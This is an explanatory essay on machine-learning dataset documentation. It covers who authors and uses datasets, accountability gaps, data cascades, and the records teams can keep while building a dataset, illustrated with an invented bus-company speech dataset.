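# Dataset Documentation and the Divide Between Dataset Authors and Practitioners

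## Who creates datasets, who uses them, and the stages in between

A machine-learning dataset is a collection of examples that people assemble to build or test a model. The model is a very large formula whose numbers software adjusts during training until its outputs match the examples. Usually one group makes a dataset and many others use it afterwards, sometimes years later and for purposes its makers never considered. Dataset documentation is any written record of what a dataset contains, how and why its makers built it, and how others may use it. *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues, 2020) argues for such records because people use and share datasets while knowing little about the decisions behind them.

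### What a dataset contains

The basic unit of a dataset is the instance, a single example. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (Ciston, 2025) describes a program that sorts pictures of dogs from pictures of cats, where one instance is a picture of a dog together with the label "dog". The label is the answer the model should learn to give. Some datasets have no labels. For example, a large body of web text for a language model may contain only the text itself.

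Whoever trains a model normally divides the instances into parts. Ciston compares the training data to a student's study guide, the validation data to practice tests that developers run while they are still making adjustments, and the testing data to the final exam. The parts have to stay separate because a model can score well simply because its training data included the test questions, just as a student who has seen the exam paper can score well without knowing the subject.

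Many current datasets are too large for anyone to look through. DataComp CommonPool, which researchers released in April 2023, holds 12.8 billion captioned pictures from the web. Viewing them all at one second each would take one person about 400 years. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited the dataset by sampling and estimation in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, and much of what follows draws on their account of how it was created.

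### The parties and what passes between them

A dataset author is a person or organization that designs, collects, labels or releases a dataset. A practitioner uses a dataset to train, test or build something. Other writers call the author a creator or producer, and the practitioner a consumer or user. A data subject is a person whose words, image, voice or records are in the dataset. Hong and colleagues distinguish the data subject from the model subject, the person a finished model makes a decision about. Their example is a job applicant screened by a model, who may or may not appear in the data used to develop it.

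Dataset authors and practitioners seldom meet. Most of what passes between them goes through hosting sites, which offer datasets for download and give each one a description page. Hugging Face is the largest such site for both datasets and models, according to *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026). A download normally comes with a license, in which the rights holder sets the terms for using, changing or sharing the data.

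A derivative is anything someone makes from an earlier dataset by copying, filtering or relabeling it, combining it with other data, or training a model on it. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) counts trained models as derivatives. This makes sense because a company that is not allowed to train on a dataset can get much the same result by downloading a model that someone else trained on it.

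A version is a fixed state of a dataset that others can cite and retrieve. Fixing a version can be difficult. CommonPool, for example, contains web addresses and captions but not the pictures, so each practitioner has to download the pictures. Two people who do so a year apart will probably get different collections, because some pages will have disappeared.

### From the first plan to withdrawal

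Hutchinson and colleagues divide dataset development into five stages borrowed from software engineering (requirements, design, implementation, testing and maintenance), and they want each stage to have a named owner. In the first two stages, the dataset's author determines who needs the data and for what, and checks whether an existing dataset would do. Teams tend to rush these stages and start collecting data. Sometimes the people who need the data change their requirements to fit an existing dataset.

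Companies create datasets to build products, while academics create them for citations and credit. Many datasets serve as benchmarks, shared tests on which researchers compare their models. Koch, Hanna and Foster (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, describe progress on benchmarks as a form of social capital for the researchers who achieve it. The people who built the benchmark tend to get less credit. Hutchinson and colleagues complained in 2020 that papers solely about datasets rarely got through review at the leading conferences. That has eased somewhat. The paper by Koch and colleagues, for example, appeared a year later in a datasets and benchmarks track at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences.

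In the third stage, implementation, dataset creators collect and filter the data. The CommonPool team started with snapshots of the web from 2014 to 2022, supplied by Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies web pages in bulk. They extracted the address of each picture and the short text that websites attach to pictures for blind readers, and managed to download 16.8 billion pairs. Then they ran filters against sexual and toxic material, marked faces with a detection program, and removed duplicates and anything that overlapped with their test sets.

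Hong and colleagues list four parties involved before a dataset is created: the data subject, the copyright owner, the person who uploaded the material, and the website host. None of them had reason to expect that the material would be used to train a model. Those who made the material may want different things in return. According to *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026), blanket license agreements could satisfy some of the financial motives of writers and other creators, but social motives such as recognition depend heavily on attribution.

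Data subjects are in the weakest position, because they can be harmed without having taken any part. Hong and colleagues estimate that at least 136,000 pictures in CommonPool show people's résumés, and that the face-blurring step missed at least 100 million real faces. Practitioners can also switch the blurring off. Hugging Face offers a tool that lets people search for their data and have it removed, but they first have to suspect that it is there. When someone found their medical records in LAION-5B, an earlier dataset of the same kind, and asked for them to be removed, one of the dataset's authors answered that the website hosting the pictures was responsible.

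Release follows testing and exposes the author to the most risk, because the author can do little about how others use their copies. CommonPool's creators meant it for academic research and stated that they did not condone its use for deployed models, yet they released the table under a license that allows commercial use. By the time of the audit, Hugging Face counted 2.2 million downloads of the DataComp datasets, half a million of them in October 2024 alone, and some people posting on the project's code page said they were downloading on behalf of a company. Candid documentation also has drawbacks for the author. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2020) proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, a document that answers a standard list of questions about it. They concede that writing one always takes time and may expose the author's organization to legal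 risk or reveal proprietary information.

The practitioner now chooses a dataset, and mostly wants speed and a good fit. Starting from existing data can save much work. For example, Peng and colleagues examined DukeMTMC-ReID, a derivative made of images cropped from DukeMTMC, a video dataset for tracking people across several cameras. As far as they could tell, its creators could produce it entirely automatically, at a fraction of the cost of filming and annotating people anew.

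These savings come with flaws that the practitioner cannot see. *Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2026) found that Caco-1.3M, a training dataset, contains 37.95% of the questions in Omni-Math, a mathematics benchmark. Its creators inherited the questions from earlier datasets rather than adding the benchmark themselves. A practitioner who trains on Caco-1.3M and then tests on Omni-Math will get an inflated score without any warning. Datasets can also expose practitioners to legal claims. Ciston warns that merely downloading certain datasets can create liability, and points to the legal trouble that Google, Microsoft and Amazon met over their use of Diversity in Faces, a dataset from IBM. Ordinary practitioners are often unsure what the law allows. Peng and colleagues found 14 separate posts on discussion sites asking whether it was legal to use models that others had trained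 on non-commercial datasets.

Maintenance, which means correcting errors and keeping the data current, is the stage that most often lacks an owner. Hutchinson and colleagues observe that funders pay for new datasets more readily than for maintaining old ones. *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (Longpre, Biderman and colleagues, 2024) reports that developers often neglect a dataset after its first release, and that the field favors one-off projects because those earn credit. The author may eventually withdraw a dataset, but this does not remove existing copies. Researchers were still using DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M, a face dataset from Microsoft, in 2020, mostly through derivatives, although the authors had taken both down in April 2019. A data subject who wants to be removed from every copy has nobody to ask because, as *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) points out,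 altered copies circulate beyond the original authors' control, with no workable route to removal.

### One person in two positions

People are authors or practitioners in relation to a particular dataset, and the same person can be both. This is common with web text corpora. Common Crawl publishes copies of the web, and the team behind C4, a widely used corpus, filtered a 2019 copy for well-formed text. That team was a practitioner with respect to Common Crawl and is an author to everyone who trains on C4. Later teams built RefinedWeb and Dolma from Common Crawl with their own filtering.

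A practitioner can become a dataset author by modifying an existing dataset. *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2024) distinguishes repurposing, which may need only light changes to the data, from recycling, which can reshape it entirely. In one of its examples, the second version of a dataset kept the same audio and video but added new labels and transcriptions. In an example of recycling, dataset makers produced pictures of single faces from an older set that showed one or several people, often at full length. In both cases, the people who changed the dataset made choices that the next practitioner will not have seen.

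Someone who adapts a dataset is both a user and an author, and has the duties of both. Ciston therefore advises them to write a new datasheet, cite the old one and explain each change. This helps only in part, because they can fully describe the new filtering, but for the original dataset they can only pass on what the first author wrote down or is still willing to answer questions about.

### Two roles or three

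Gebru and colleagues designed datasheets for two groups, dataset creators and dataset consumers. They wanted creators to reflect on their work as they did it, and consumers to have the information they needed to choose well. They thought datasheets might also be valuable to policy makers, consumer advocates and the people whose data is included.

In *Data Cards*, Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022) propose three roles, after working for 24 months with 12 teams at a large technology company on structured summaries of datasets. Producers create the dataset and its documentation. Agents read the documentation and have the power to decide how they or others use the data. Users interact with finished products, whereas Hong and colleagues use "dataset user" to mean a practitioner.

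The category of agents is useful because it includes both practitioners in the usual sense and reviewers who may never open the data. Google Research's Data Cards Playbook lists policy experts, legal entities, investigative journalists and community representatives as examples of such reviewers. In a sizeable organization, they may well have the last word, since a lawyer can stop a project even if its engineers are satisfied with the data. Reviewers need documentation they can follow without running any code. Pushkarna and colleagues found that producers had been writing for readers with deep technical knowledge and experience of similar datasets, and that few actual readers fit that description.

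| Position | Gebru and colleagues | Pushkarna and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes and releases the dataset | Creator | Producer | Curator, annotator |
| Trains or builds with it | Consumer | Agent | Dataset user |
| Decides on its use without handling it | No separate role | Agent (reviewer) | No separate role |
| Uses a product built on it | No separate role | User | Model user |
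| Is in the data | Possible further reader | No separate role | Data subject |

The three-role scheme handles data subjects less well. Google Research lists people who "implicitly or explicitly contribute data" under producers, and lists contributors again under users. This works for a customer who agrees to share data with a product, but poorly for someone whose résumé a crawler found on a web page, since that person did not intend to contribute data and may never use the product. Hong and colleagues treat data subjects as a separate role, which makes their scheme more useful for questions of harm.

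### Why reuse is not the last stage

Accounts of research data commonly describe a life cycle of collection, analysis, storage, and finally reuse by someone else. *The ripple effect of dataset reuse* (2023) argues that this order does not explain the more complex lives of machine-learning datasets. Hutchinson and colleagues had already described a "non-linear cycle", which treats new requirements for an existing dataset as a new round of the first stage, not as part of maintenance. On that view, a practitioner with a new purpose is in the same position as the dataset's original author, and has to test the existing data against requirements it was not built to meet.

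Li and colleagues used AI agents to trace the sources of 83 popular text datasets for post-training, the later phase in which developers shape a language model with selected examples. They found 430 datasets and 971 links in which one dataset derives from another. NuminaMath, a mathematics dataset, was built from earlier collections and is now a source for 13 others. Mathematics datasets had almost three generations of ancestors on average, while general-purpose datasets had about one. A dataset can also inherit the same material by more than one route. In open-instruct-v1, 46.48% of the entries were redundant because it included both a collection and a larger one that already contained it.

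Outsiders have trouble finding out which datasets a model or another dataset was built from. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that only 7.1% of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face have their training datasets listed in structured, machine-readable fields. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) reports just 68 identifiable dependencies among 2,406 datasets. Li and colleagues found many more, partly because they chose prominent datasets and partly because their agents read the papers, blog posts and project pages where authors mention their sources in passing.

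## Why the decisions behind a dataset seldom reach its users

Hutchinson and colleagues argue that records of how datasets came about are scarce mainly because the field places little value on making data. They base this argument on comparing datasets to infrastructure such as computer networks, and they take their remedy from software engineering.

### Datasets as infrastructure

Many people build on a popular dataset through a standard format, much as they would on a network, without needing to know who made it or how. Hutchinson and colleagues also describe datasets as "infrastructure" in a second sense, taken from social research, because a dataset fixes categories through which its users see the world. For example, if a dataset labels pictures of people using only two genders, a model that learns from those labels cannot output a third.

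People take infrastructure for granted once it works. A company's networks get blamed when they fail, but the team that improves them struggles to show what the improvement was worth. Similar neglect can hide flaws in a dataset for years. ImageNet, a large collection of labeled pictures, dates from the late 2000s, but researchers identified some of its problems only in 2019.

Benchmark contests make this worse. Researchers can compare two algorithms fairly only if both run on the same data, so they keep the data fixed and write about the algorithms. Each team that adopts a benchmark makes it more useful for comparison, but the benchmark's authors get little of the credit, so they have little reason to spend time collecting data carefully or explaining what they did. Later users can't see the choices behind the finished dataset, and they value the work even less. Hutchinson and colleagues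 call this a vicious circle.

In 2020, some textbooks gave data little or no space, and some datasets had no version control or permanent identifiers. People who create datasets seem to share this low regard for data work. *Do Datasets Have Politics?* (2021) analyzed 114 publications that introduced computer vision datasets and found that their writers tended to value efficiency over care and work on models over work on data.

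But Hutchinson and colleagues did not measure how common poor documentation is, and the vicious circle is not its only possible cause. Gebru and colleagues concede that documentation takes time, carries legal risk and can reveal secrets, which may be enough to keep an author quiet. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) checked 100 popular datasets and found that their authors most often explained how to use the data and said very little about how they had generated it or would maintain it. The vicious circle could explain this, but so could self-interest, since instructions attract users while a frank account of how the data was collected mostly invites criticism.

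Writing more documentation also adds to the work that nobody rewards. Hutchinson and colleagues recognize this difficulty and want organizations to make the writing a central part of someone's job. They hope the documents will raise the standing of data work by showing who contributed what. Even if they are right, somebody has to pay for the writing before its benefits appear.

### Fitness for a purpose

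Making a dataset is, on this argument, a form of engineering. Scientists want to know that something is true, whereas engineers want to know how to achieve something, and they judge a product by whether it serves its purpose. Engineers also use "model" in an older sense, to mean a simplified representation of something, such as a bridge, that keeps only what matters for the purpose. Hutchinson and colleagues regard datasets as models in this sense, so a dataset with no errors can still suit one purpose and fail another.

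*Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Olsson, 2026) reports interviews with 16 practitioners from nine organizations, held between April and June 2026. Nine of the practitioners worked in automotive and other safety-critical fields. One, who worked on data from vehicle fleets, described a collection of crash records that lacked the most severe crashes because those crashes destroy the recording hardware. A team can therefore study 10,000 crashes and still miss the most important tenth, which by this person's estimate accounts for 95% of fatal accidents. The records might be good enough for estimating the cost of minor repairs, but they would mislead anyone trying to prevent deaths. Every record in the files may be correct, so a practitioner could not find the gap by inspecting them and would need someone who knows the hardware to point it out.

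Hutchinson and colleagues advise practitioners to treat a dataset as "guilty until proven innocent", a rule they adapt from an engineer's advice about models of structures. Practitioners therefore have to test the data against written requirements, so the researchers propose a document for each of their five stages. They accept that a dataset may still have faults, and note that the Apollo missions flew with known program errors, which engineers had documented and whose effects they understood before launch.

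### Three barriers to accountability

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers that keep people from being held accountable for harm done by computer systems. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, applies them to machine learning. Hutchinson and colleagues apply three of the four to datasets.

The barrier of many hands arises when so many people contribute to a system that nobody can tell whose decision caused the harm. Dataset teams often have no clear division of responsibility, buy data from suppliers or take it from the web, and may not know who labeled it. A LAION-5B author held the hosting website responsible for the medical records, which was self-serving but had some basis, because the website had published them first. Hutchinson and colleagues want a named owner for each stage, which would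 at least make clear which decisions were the author's.

A dataset's author should state what it is unsuitable for, and a practitioner should check that it suits their intended use. If neither does and someone is harmed, it is hard to say how much each is to blame. Cooper and colleagues discuss the same problem for models that one company trains and another adapts. They regard tracing such harms as a solvable technical problem, but they offer no rule for dividing the blame.

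Nissenbaum's second barrier is the habit of calling errors "bugs", as if they were a natural hazard for which nobody is at fault. Hutchinson and colleagues call unplanned flaws in a dataset "unintended artifacts". They suggest writing down the intended properties, so that a departure from them counts as a mistake, and having testers search for harm the dataset's authors did not foresee. Cooper and colleagues observe that as debugging tools improve, an error that was once excusable can become negligent. Machine learning can instead make errors easier to excuse, because its developers expect some. In their hypothetical example, a model for detecting skin cancer has a promised accuracy of 94%, and its developers can describe any wrong diagnosis as part of the other 6%.

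The third barrier is the use of the computer as a scapegoat. Nissenbaum compares blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which played a part but intended nothing. With datasets, people blame a model's unfair decisions on biased data, as though nobody had chosen the data. This excuse is especially tempting when the data comes from an application's logs or from another model, because no person seems to have created it. Hutchinson and colleagues want dataset authors to justify in writing the decision to use such data.

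They leave out the fourth barrier, ownership without liability, as beyond the scope of their paper. Nissenbaum used the term for software companies' practice of claiming ownership of their products while denying responsibility for them in the terms of use. The omission is considerable because a complete record of who made each decision may be of little use to an injured person if the law doesn't hold the decision-maker liable.

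### Information, deliberation and consequences

Hutchinson and colleagues divide accountability into three phases. The people who made the decisions supply information, then a forum discusses it and can ask for more, and then the forum imposes consequences. The political scientist Mark Bovens uses "forum" for whoever is entitled to an explanation and may judge it. According to Cooper and colleagues, this could be a government agency, a professional society, journalists, or the people harmed and their lawyers.

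Documentation belongs to the first phase, which is why Hutchinson and colleagues call it necessary but not sufficient. Without records, a forum has little to examine, but even with excellent ones it may never meet or may lack the power to act. Their paper focuses on the first phase but also recommends audits and reviews at every stage of development.

Inside a company, the later phases are fairly easy to arrange. A reviewer can read the plan for a dataset, send it back with questions, and stop the release if the answers are poor. Nobody has that authority over a dataset that strangers download for free. Practitioners can decline to use it, but they usually cannot compel its author to answer them. *No One to Blame* (2026) lists conditions under which nobody can answer for harm done by AI, and it similarly separates shared responsibility within an organization from supply chains between organizations.

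### Data cascades

Hutchinson and colleagues argued mostly from analogy and earlier literature, but interviews with practitioners soon provided more direct evidence. *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) is based on interviews with 53 people in India, the United States, and East and West Africa who were building AI for uses such as cancer detection, lending and wildlife protection. The title is a remark by one of them. The interviews took place from May to July 2020, before companies built much of their AI on large language models.

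The study introduced the term "data cascade" for a chain of events in which a data problem causes worse problems later. For example, developers trained models on clean images to detect eye disease, and the models failed in use when specks of dust got into the images. Some cascades went unnoticed for two or three years. Of the 53 practitioners, 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a given project.

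These figures show that trouble with data was common in this group, but not how common it was in the field. Sambasivan and colleagues recruited people through professional networks and personal contacts, relied on participants' accounts of their own projects, and used a broad definition. They identified four causes and counted how many practitioners reported each.

| Cause of the cascade | All (53) | India (23) | East and West Africa (14) | United States (16) |
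|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions in the physical world | 54.7% | 56.5% | 42.9% | 62.5% |
| Too little knowledge of the subject | 43.4% | 47.8% | 57.1% | 25% |
| Conflicting rewards | 32.1% | 30.4% | 57.1% | 12.5% |
| Poor documentation between organizations | 20.8% | 17.4% | 35.7% | 12.5% |

Poor documentation was the least reported problem, mentioned by 11 people, but it could still have serious consequences. A robotics team in the United States lost four months of medical data because information about the data was missing and collaborators had changed its structure without understanding the context. A clean energy team had to guess the timestamps on data from a power plant, and the guesses did not match the team's satellite images.

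Documentation can only partly address the more common causes. Wind and rain can move a traffic camera after a dataset is complete, and a model that depends on the camera may then fail. A maintenance plan could include camera checks, but someone still has to do them. Pay was another problem. One health worker in India lost interest in recording data carefully because the salary stayed at 3,000 rupees a month however good the work was. This supports the claim that data work is undervalued, but it also shows that more credit at conferences would not help everyone who does this work.

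There is less evidence on whether documentation prevents such failures. Based on software research, Hutchinson and colleagues expected it to help most with maintenance, since people forget what they did and staff leave. They called for more empirical evaluation of its costs and benefits for data. Sambasivan and colleagues offer a few encouraging cases. One team had a rare chance to collect data in a Nordic ocean, so it wrote a plan beforehand and took thorough field notes. When a problem appeared later, a note giving the time of a lunch break helped the team diagnose it and save a large part of the dataset. Cases like this show that a record can be valuable, but not how often it is worth the effort of keeping.

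### Authors who have not seen all their data

In *The social construction of datasets*, Orr and Crawford (2024) interviewed 18 dataset authors between July and September 2022. They chose interviewees by first looking for the most cited datasets of the time. The interviewees had worked on Common Crawl, C4, LAION-5B, the film-rating dataset MovieLens and many others. Most worked at universities or nonprofits, and two-thirds of the interviews were with people in the United States.

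Some dataset authors made their choices under pressure or hardly made them at all, unlike the author Hutchinson and colleagues picture, who has reasons but fails to write them down. One author began a collection of Amazon reviews by asking what was the biggest possible dataset of its kind. A C4 author described looking for the fastest way to satisfy the constraints. The team behind a dataset showing people assembling IKEA furniture wanted a balance of men and women, but kept a collection with too many men because they were short of time and money and did not want to discard what they had. Practitioners would benefit from knowing any of this, but authors have less to gain from publishing it and may not think of a choice forced by lack of money as a design decision.

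A deeper problem is that dataset authors may not know what a large dataset contains. One C4 author said that a dataset eventually becomes too large to audit, especially by hand, and Orr and Crawford found that dataset authors rarely looked at the data they had collected. They can document how they collected and filtered it, but not contents that nobody has seen. Orr and Crawford also found them ambivalent about who is responsible for a dataset, and the size of the datasets made some of them feel less accountable. One person at Common Crawl preferred improving future collections to repairing old ones, although other people continued to use the old ones.

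Later interviews suggest that good intentions do not remove these obstacles. For *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets*, Zhao and Scheuerman (2024) spoke to 30 people in universities and industry who had set out to make fair datasets. These curators reported difficulties throughout the dataset life cycle, and others that came from the field as a whole. Zhao and Scheuerman therefore recommend changes to the system, not only to individual conduct.

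Companies are the hardest to study. Orr and Crawford found private-sector employees generally reluctant to talk. *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (2025) draws on 29 people from 14 American organizations, and its researchers also had trouble recruiting participants because of competition in AI and the sensitivity of the subject. Companies with the most to hide are probably underrepresented in this kind of research.

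### Where the comparison with software strains

Hutchinson and colleagues concede that a dataset can't be released and described as a fixed version, the way a program can, when a system trains continuously on incoming data. The data changes from day to day, and nobody decides on each addition. They propose describing the pipeline that processes the data, testing its output automatically against written requirements, and alerting someone when the output doesn't meet them.

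This works well for faults that a simple rule can detect, such as a missing value, but less well for errors of judgment. An engineer told Gopinath and colleagues that people labeling laser scanner measurements had put some road markings in the wrong place. The engineer's team could not detect these errors with its checking script, and there were too many labels to review by hand, so it trained a first model and ran it over all the data. Where the model's output differed greatly from a label, the team assumed the label was wrong and corrected it. This method covers far more data than human reviewers could, but the model was trained on labels of the same kind and may have learned the same mistakes.

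AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, create data that fits the comparison even less. An agent may save notes as it works and act on them later. One interviewee described a coding agent that responded strangely until its users cleared its memory and reloaded the code. No author had collected or released that memory, and interviewees said that nobody in their organizations was responsible for it. Only three of the 16 interviewees discussed the subject in depth, so the problem may differ elsewhere.

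Dividing work into stages with separate owners also has a weakness, because it could encourage people to take responsibility only for the parts they control. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites interviews by Widder and Nafus, published in 2023, which suggest that engineers who build separate components may have this attitude. Three years later, Gopinath and colleagues found something similar. Teams could explain their own data source, model or check, but no one was responsible for the connections between them, and a defect could pass through several stages that each looked correct.

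Hutchinson and colleagues partly address this by asking testers to compare the finished dataset with its original requirements, not just with the output of the previous stage. Gopinath and colleagues go further and suggest that organizations take ownership of the whole chain of evidence, from data collection to the decisions a system makes. A company can appoint an owner for the data it controls. But if a university filters a nonprofit's web data and a company trains on the result, none of the three has the authority to appoint an owner for the whole chain.

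## Recording decisions while the dataset is built

Even when nobody owns the whole chain, each organization in it can record its own decisions. A team writes a development record while it builds a dataset, stating what it decided, why, and who was responsible. Hutchinson and colleagues propose five such records, modeled on the documents software teams keep. Four cover the period before release, and the fifth, the maintenance plan, sets out how the dataset's owner will find and correct errors and outdated data afterward.

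| Record | Main questions | People involved |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements specification | Does anyone need data, and who? What will they use it for? What properties should it have? | Requirements owner, stakeholders, reviewer |
| Design document | Would an existing dataset do? If not, how will the team meet the requirements, and with what tradeoffs and assumptions? | Design owner, subject expert, reviewer |
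| Implementation diary | How did the team carry out the design, and why in that way? What did it not foresee? | Implementation owner, people who collect or label the data |
| Testing report | Does the dataset meet its requirements? Is it safe? Should anyone use it? | Data scientist, adversarial tester |

Stakeholders are the people who need the data or will be affected by its use. A team should write the first two records before it collects anything. Hutchinson and colleagues object to collecting data in a hurry and justifying the choices afterwards, when a team can pick whatever reasons suit the data it has.

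### Stating what is needed

In this invented example, a bus company wants a telephone line that understands spoken questions about timetables. It serves two regions, A and B, and the speech software it has tried often misunderstands callers from region B. The company asks a small team to build a speech dataset with at least 600 speakers and 20 recordings from each. At least 30% of the speakers must come from region B.

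These figures and the reasons for them go into the requirements specification. The template by Hutchinson and colleagues opens with the motivation, the intended uses, and the uses the data is not meant for. The bus company, for example, might rule out identifying callers by voice. For each use, the writers should say who makes the decisions, whom they affect, and what happens, where, when and why. The requirements follow, each named so that testers can refer to it later. They cover the source of the data, the individual examples, the mix of examples, labeling and filtering, performance, upkeep and sharing.

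The template also has space for two or three mock examples of the data. These take minutes to write and can expose a misunderstanding while it is still easy to fix. *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a Brazilian government project in which one group expected software to return three categories, each with a score, and received one category with three scores. Another field covers the likely consequences of using data that meets every requirement, which gives the writers a reason to check whether they have asked for the right things. Hutchinson and colleagues suggest a "premortem" for the same purpose, in which people imagine that the project has failed and try to explain why. Someone at the bus company might then realize that older people make many of the calls and that nobody has mentioned age.

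*AI Competitions and Benchmarks* has a similar list of questions for the first meeting between the people who request a dataset and the people who will build it. It includes practical matters that are easy to put off, such as who will own the rights, who will be legally responsible, and when the data is due. It also advises choosing a simple model in advance to try out on the data, because a dataset will probably be useless if nobody can assess it on a real learning task.

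A requirement has to be precise enough to test. "At least 30% from region B" could refer to where speakers grew up or where they live now. For a dataset about accents, where they grew up is probably the better definition. It is also unclear whether the 30% refers to speakers or recordings. The two percentages are the same here because every speaker makes 20 recordings, but they would differ if some people recorded more than others.

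Labeling needs especially precise requirements because many people have to apply the same rules. Peng, Saeeda and colleagues (2025), in *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)*, offer two templates for writing them. In the first, the company that needs the labels and the firm that supplies them agree on goals, quotas, quality thresholds, and an owner for the instructions. In their example, which concerns emergency braking in cars, at least 10% of the people shown must be wheelchair users and 15% e-scooter users, and labelers must find more than 99% of all road users. The second template breaks the instructions into single rules, each with a trigger, an action, a reason and a test. For example, labelers must mark wheelchair users because the braking system would otherwise predict that they move as fast as cyclists. A labeler who knows this reason can make a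 sensible guess about someone on a slow mobility scooter.

Peng and colleagues compared their templates with 18 known types of labeling error and concluded that the templates address at least one cause of each. The comparison was theoretical, used a simplified example, and may reflect their own hopes for the templates. They had yet to try the templates with working labelers.

### Why requirements go unwritten

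Hutchinson and colleagues list several ways this stage can go wrong. Stakeholders may not share their needs or may hesitate to commit to them in writing. Different groups may use different words for the same thing, or fail to agree.

The most tempting mistake is to change the requirements to fit data already in hand. Suppose the bus company is offered a cheap collection of recordings, nearly all from region A, and decides that accents matter less than it had thought. The dataset will then pass its tests, but the phone line will still make mistakes in recognizing speech from region B. The specification therefore has a changelog and a sign-off grid, which show who changed a requirement, when, and who approved it. If the company had instead stopped running buses in region B, it could reasonably drop the 30% rule. A reviewer needs the changelog to tell these two cases apart.

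From January 2025 to March 2026, Ferreira and colleagues followed the Brazilian project, in which a team was building software to sort more than 60,000 proposals from citizens by theme. The researchers reconstructed 95 requirements and criteria from 43 project files. The team had stated only 38 of them (40%) in a task description or meeting note. It had written down 13 of the 21 things the software should do, but none of the 17 criteria for judging whether the project succeeded. One interviewee had expected "a high hit rate" but admitted that nobody had defined it.

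The themes caused the most trouble. A list of categories passed through several groups and seemed nearly finished when it was rejected as "not at all what I want". The team eventually adapted a vocabulary the federal government already used. Managers knew its terms, but a former director of the body that ran the platform called it the language of the administration and not of the citizen. None of the six people interviewed reported that anyone had checked the vocabulary with citizens.

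The study's first author was an engineer on the project, which gave the researchers unusual access but meant he was analyzing decisions he had taken part in. The researchers had no files from the government, so officials may have written down more than the study shows.

This case supports writing requirements down, but it also shows the limits of doing so at the start. Many of the team's requirements emerged only when people saw what they disliked in actual results, and more meetings beforehand would probably not have produced them. One dataset author interviewed by Orr and Crawford (2024) in *Building Better Datasets* said that a first version has "almost zero chance" of being the final one. *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* therefore recommends a quick first pass through the whole cycle to find what the requirements and design have missed. For the bus company, this could mean recording 20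 people, testing the result, and revising the specification before paying for the other 580.

### Planning how to meet the requirements

A requirement describes what the data must be like and why, while a design decision describes how the team will get it. Hutchinson and colleagues compare this to software, where a requirement might be that a function returns a sorted list, and the design would be the choice of sorting method. For the bus company, the 30% share is a requirement, and recruiting people through community centers is part of the design.

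Teams often confuse the specification with the design document, which can tie them to a method that isn't working. If the specification said "recruit 180 people through community centers in region B", the team would have to keep using the centers even if hardly anyone there volunteered. Putting the method in the design document lets the team switch to newspaper advertisements without asking the company to reconsider what it needs.

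The design document should first establish that no existing dataset will do. The template has a field for how the team searched and a table that compares the planned dataset with the alternatives on intended use, size, sampling, labels and expected performance. The bus team might find one large speech dataset with hardly any speakers from region B, and another with the right accents but only recordings of people reading the news aloud. To rule these out properly, the team has to test them against its requirements, so some testing happens before it collects any data.

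The rest of the template covers the sources, the choice and training of labelers, the measurement of quality, privacy, and estimates of time and cost. The team also records which correlations it will accept and which it won't. According to Orr and Crawford, the makers of the IKEA furniture dataset tried to prevent one such correlation by filming different people assembling different furniture in each of five settings, so that a model could not guess the action from the background.

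Many design decisions are tradeoffs that users cannot see in the finished data. WinoGrande, a language test, used a filter to remove easy questions. But questions with mistakes are also hard to answer, so the filter tended to keep faulty questions along with difficult ones, which anyone using the test would want to know.

Balancing a dataset of fixed size across more attributes leaves fewer examples in each group. If the bus team balances its 600 speakers across two regions, two genders and three age groups, there are 12 combinations with an average of 50 speakers each. Adding three levels of education makes 36 combinations, with an average of fewer than 17 speakers each. The team should record in the design document which combinations it decided not to balance.

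The typical failure at this stage is to overlook something that nobody can fix later. *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* gives the example of a team that collects data through an online survey but forgets to ask participants for written consent, which makes the answers unusable. A reviewer from outside the team may notice such a gap. Hutchinson and colleagues also advise the writers to consider "what questions would you dread being asked?"

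### Keeping a diary of the work

An implementation diary is a dated record of what the team did, why it did it, and what it did not expect. Hutchinson and colleagues compare it to the comments programmers leave in their code. They provide templates for the other three records but not for this one, which depends heavily on the tools a team uses.

In the bus example, an entry might read: "March 12. The partner center in region B has canceled its last three sessions. To meet the deadline, the collection lead has decided to fill the places with speakers from region A." This takes a minute to write. Without it, someone who later noticed the lack of speakers from region B would have to guess whether the team had been careless, unlucky or short of money.

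Software can keep much of the record automatically. *Med-CRAFT* (2025) describes a system for building medical question-and-answer datasets with the help of AI models. For each item, the system stores the operation that produced it, the inputs and settings, the model version, and the time. It also logs every approval, rejection and correction by a human reviewer. These records are meant to show when, why, how and by whom an item was made or changed.

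Of these, "why" is the hardest to automate. A log can show that a reviewer rejected an answer at 3:15, but it includes the reason only if the reviewer enters one. Hutchinson and colleagues make the same point about digital traces in general, so they want the diary to concentrate on reasons. They suggest building comment fields into collection and labeling software, or using a task tracker that holds each decision until someone justifies it.

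Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) conclude in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that labeling teams treat many small decisions as defaults and neither question nor document them. They reviewed research on labeling quality and interviewed ten people who had worked on labeling teams. They also distinguish five sources of trouble in labeling: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity, and the identity of the labeler.

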